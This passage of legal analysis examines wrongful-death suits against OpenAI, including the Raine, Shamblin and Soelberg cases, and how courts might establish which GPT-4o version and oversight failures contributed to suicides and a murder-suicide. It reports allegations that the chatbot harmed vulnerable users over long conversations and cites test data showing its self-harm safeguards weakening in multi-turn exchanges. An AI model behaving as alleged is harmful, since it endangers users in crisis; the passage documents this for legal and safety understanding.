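Their strongest test result comes from OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5. On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent single prompts but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. This is good evidence that the single-prompt test missed a weakness, but it doesn't show what another version would have done in Adam's conversations, which ran to thousands of chats.

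The parents blame the model's oversight as well as the model itself. They allege that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or flagged them for human review, and that it already blocked requests for copyrighted text automatically. If they are right, both the model and its oversight contributed to the death. OpenAI supplies both in ChatGPT, so the family may not need to separate them to hold the company responsible. But a customer suing over a shop's AI assistant could face a model provider and a shop that blame each other.

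*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported on 26 November that OpenAI had denied responsibility in a court filing. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Even if a court accepted this argument, ChatGPT could still have been a joint cause.

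In another case, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs make a more direct claim about a version change. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If his account includes chats from before the upgrade, they would give investigators a baseline. Investigators could then replay some of his later messages on the earlier model to see whether its replies would have differed.

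Lawyers for Shamblin's parents and other plaintiffs asked for their cases to be handled together, partly because they involved the same product "(and even version)". The cases are all about GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the weights behind that name several times between May 2024 and August 2025. Each case therefore requires the dates of its conversations and the snapshot that produced the responses.

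On 3 February 2026, a California Superior Court judge granted coordination of 12 cases, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. By 1 December, 33 lawsuits had been coordinated, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, described the company's liability as undecided. These are state cases, so California's evidence rules apply instead of Federal Rule 407.

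Rule 407 does apply to a federal lawsuit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. The Daily Journal reports that Soelberg killed his mother and himself on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. His estate sued in federal court over his suicide, after the executor of her estate had sued in state court over her killing. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue. He made no finding on causation, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model's behaviour caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The same model and conversations preceded both deaths, but a different reply might have prevented only one of them.
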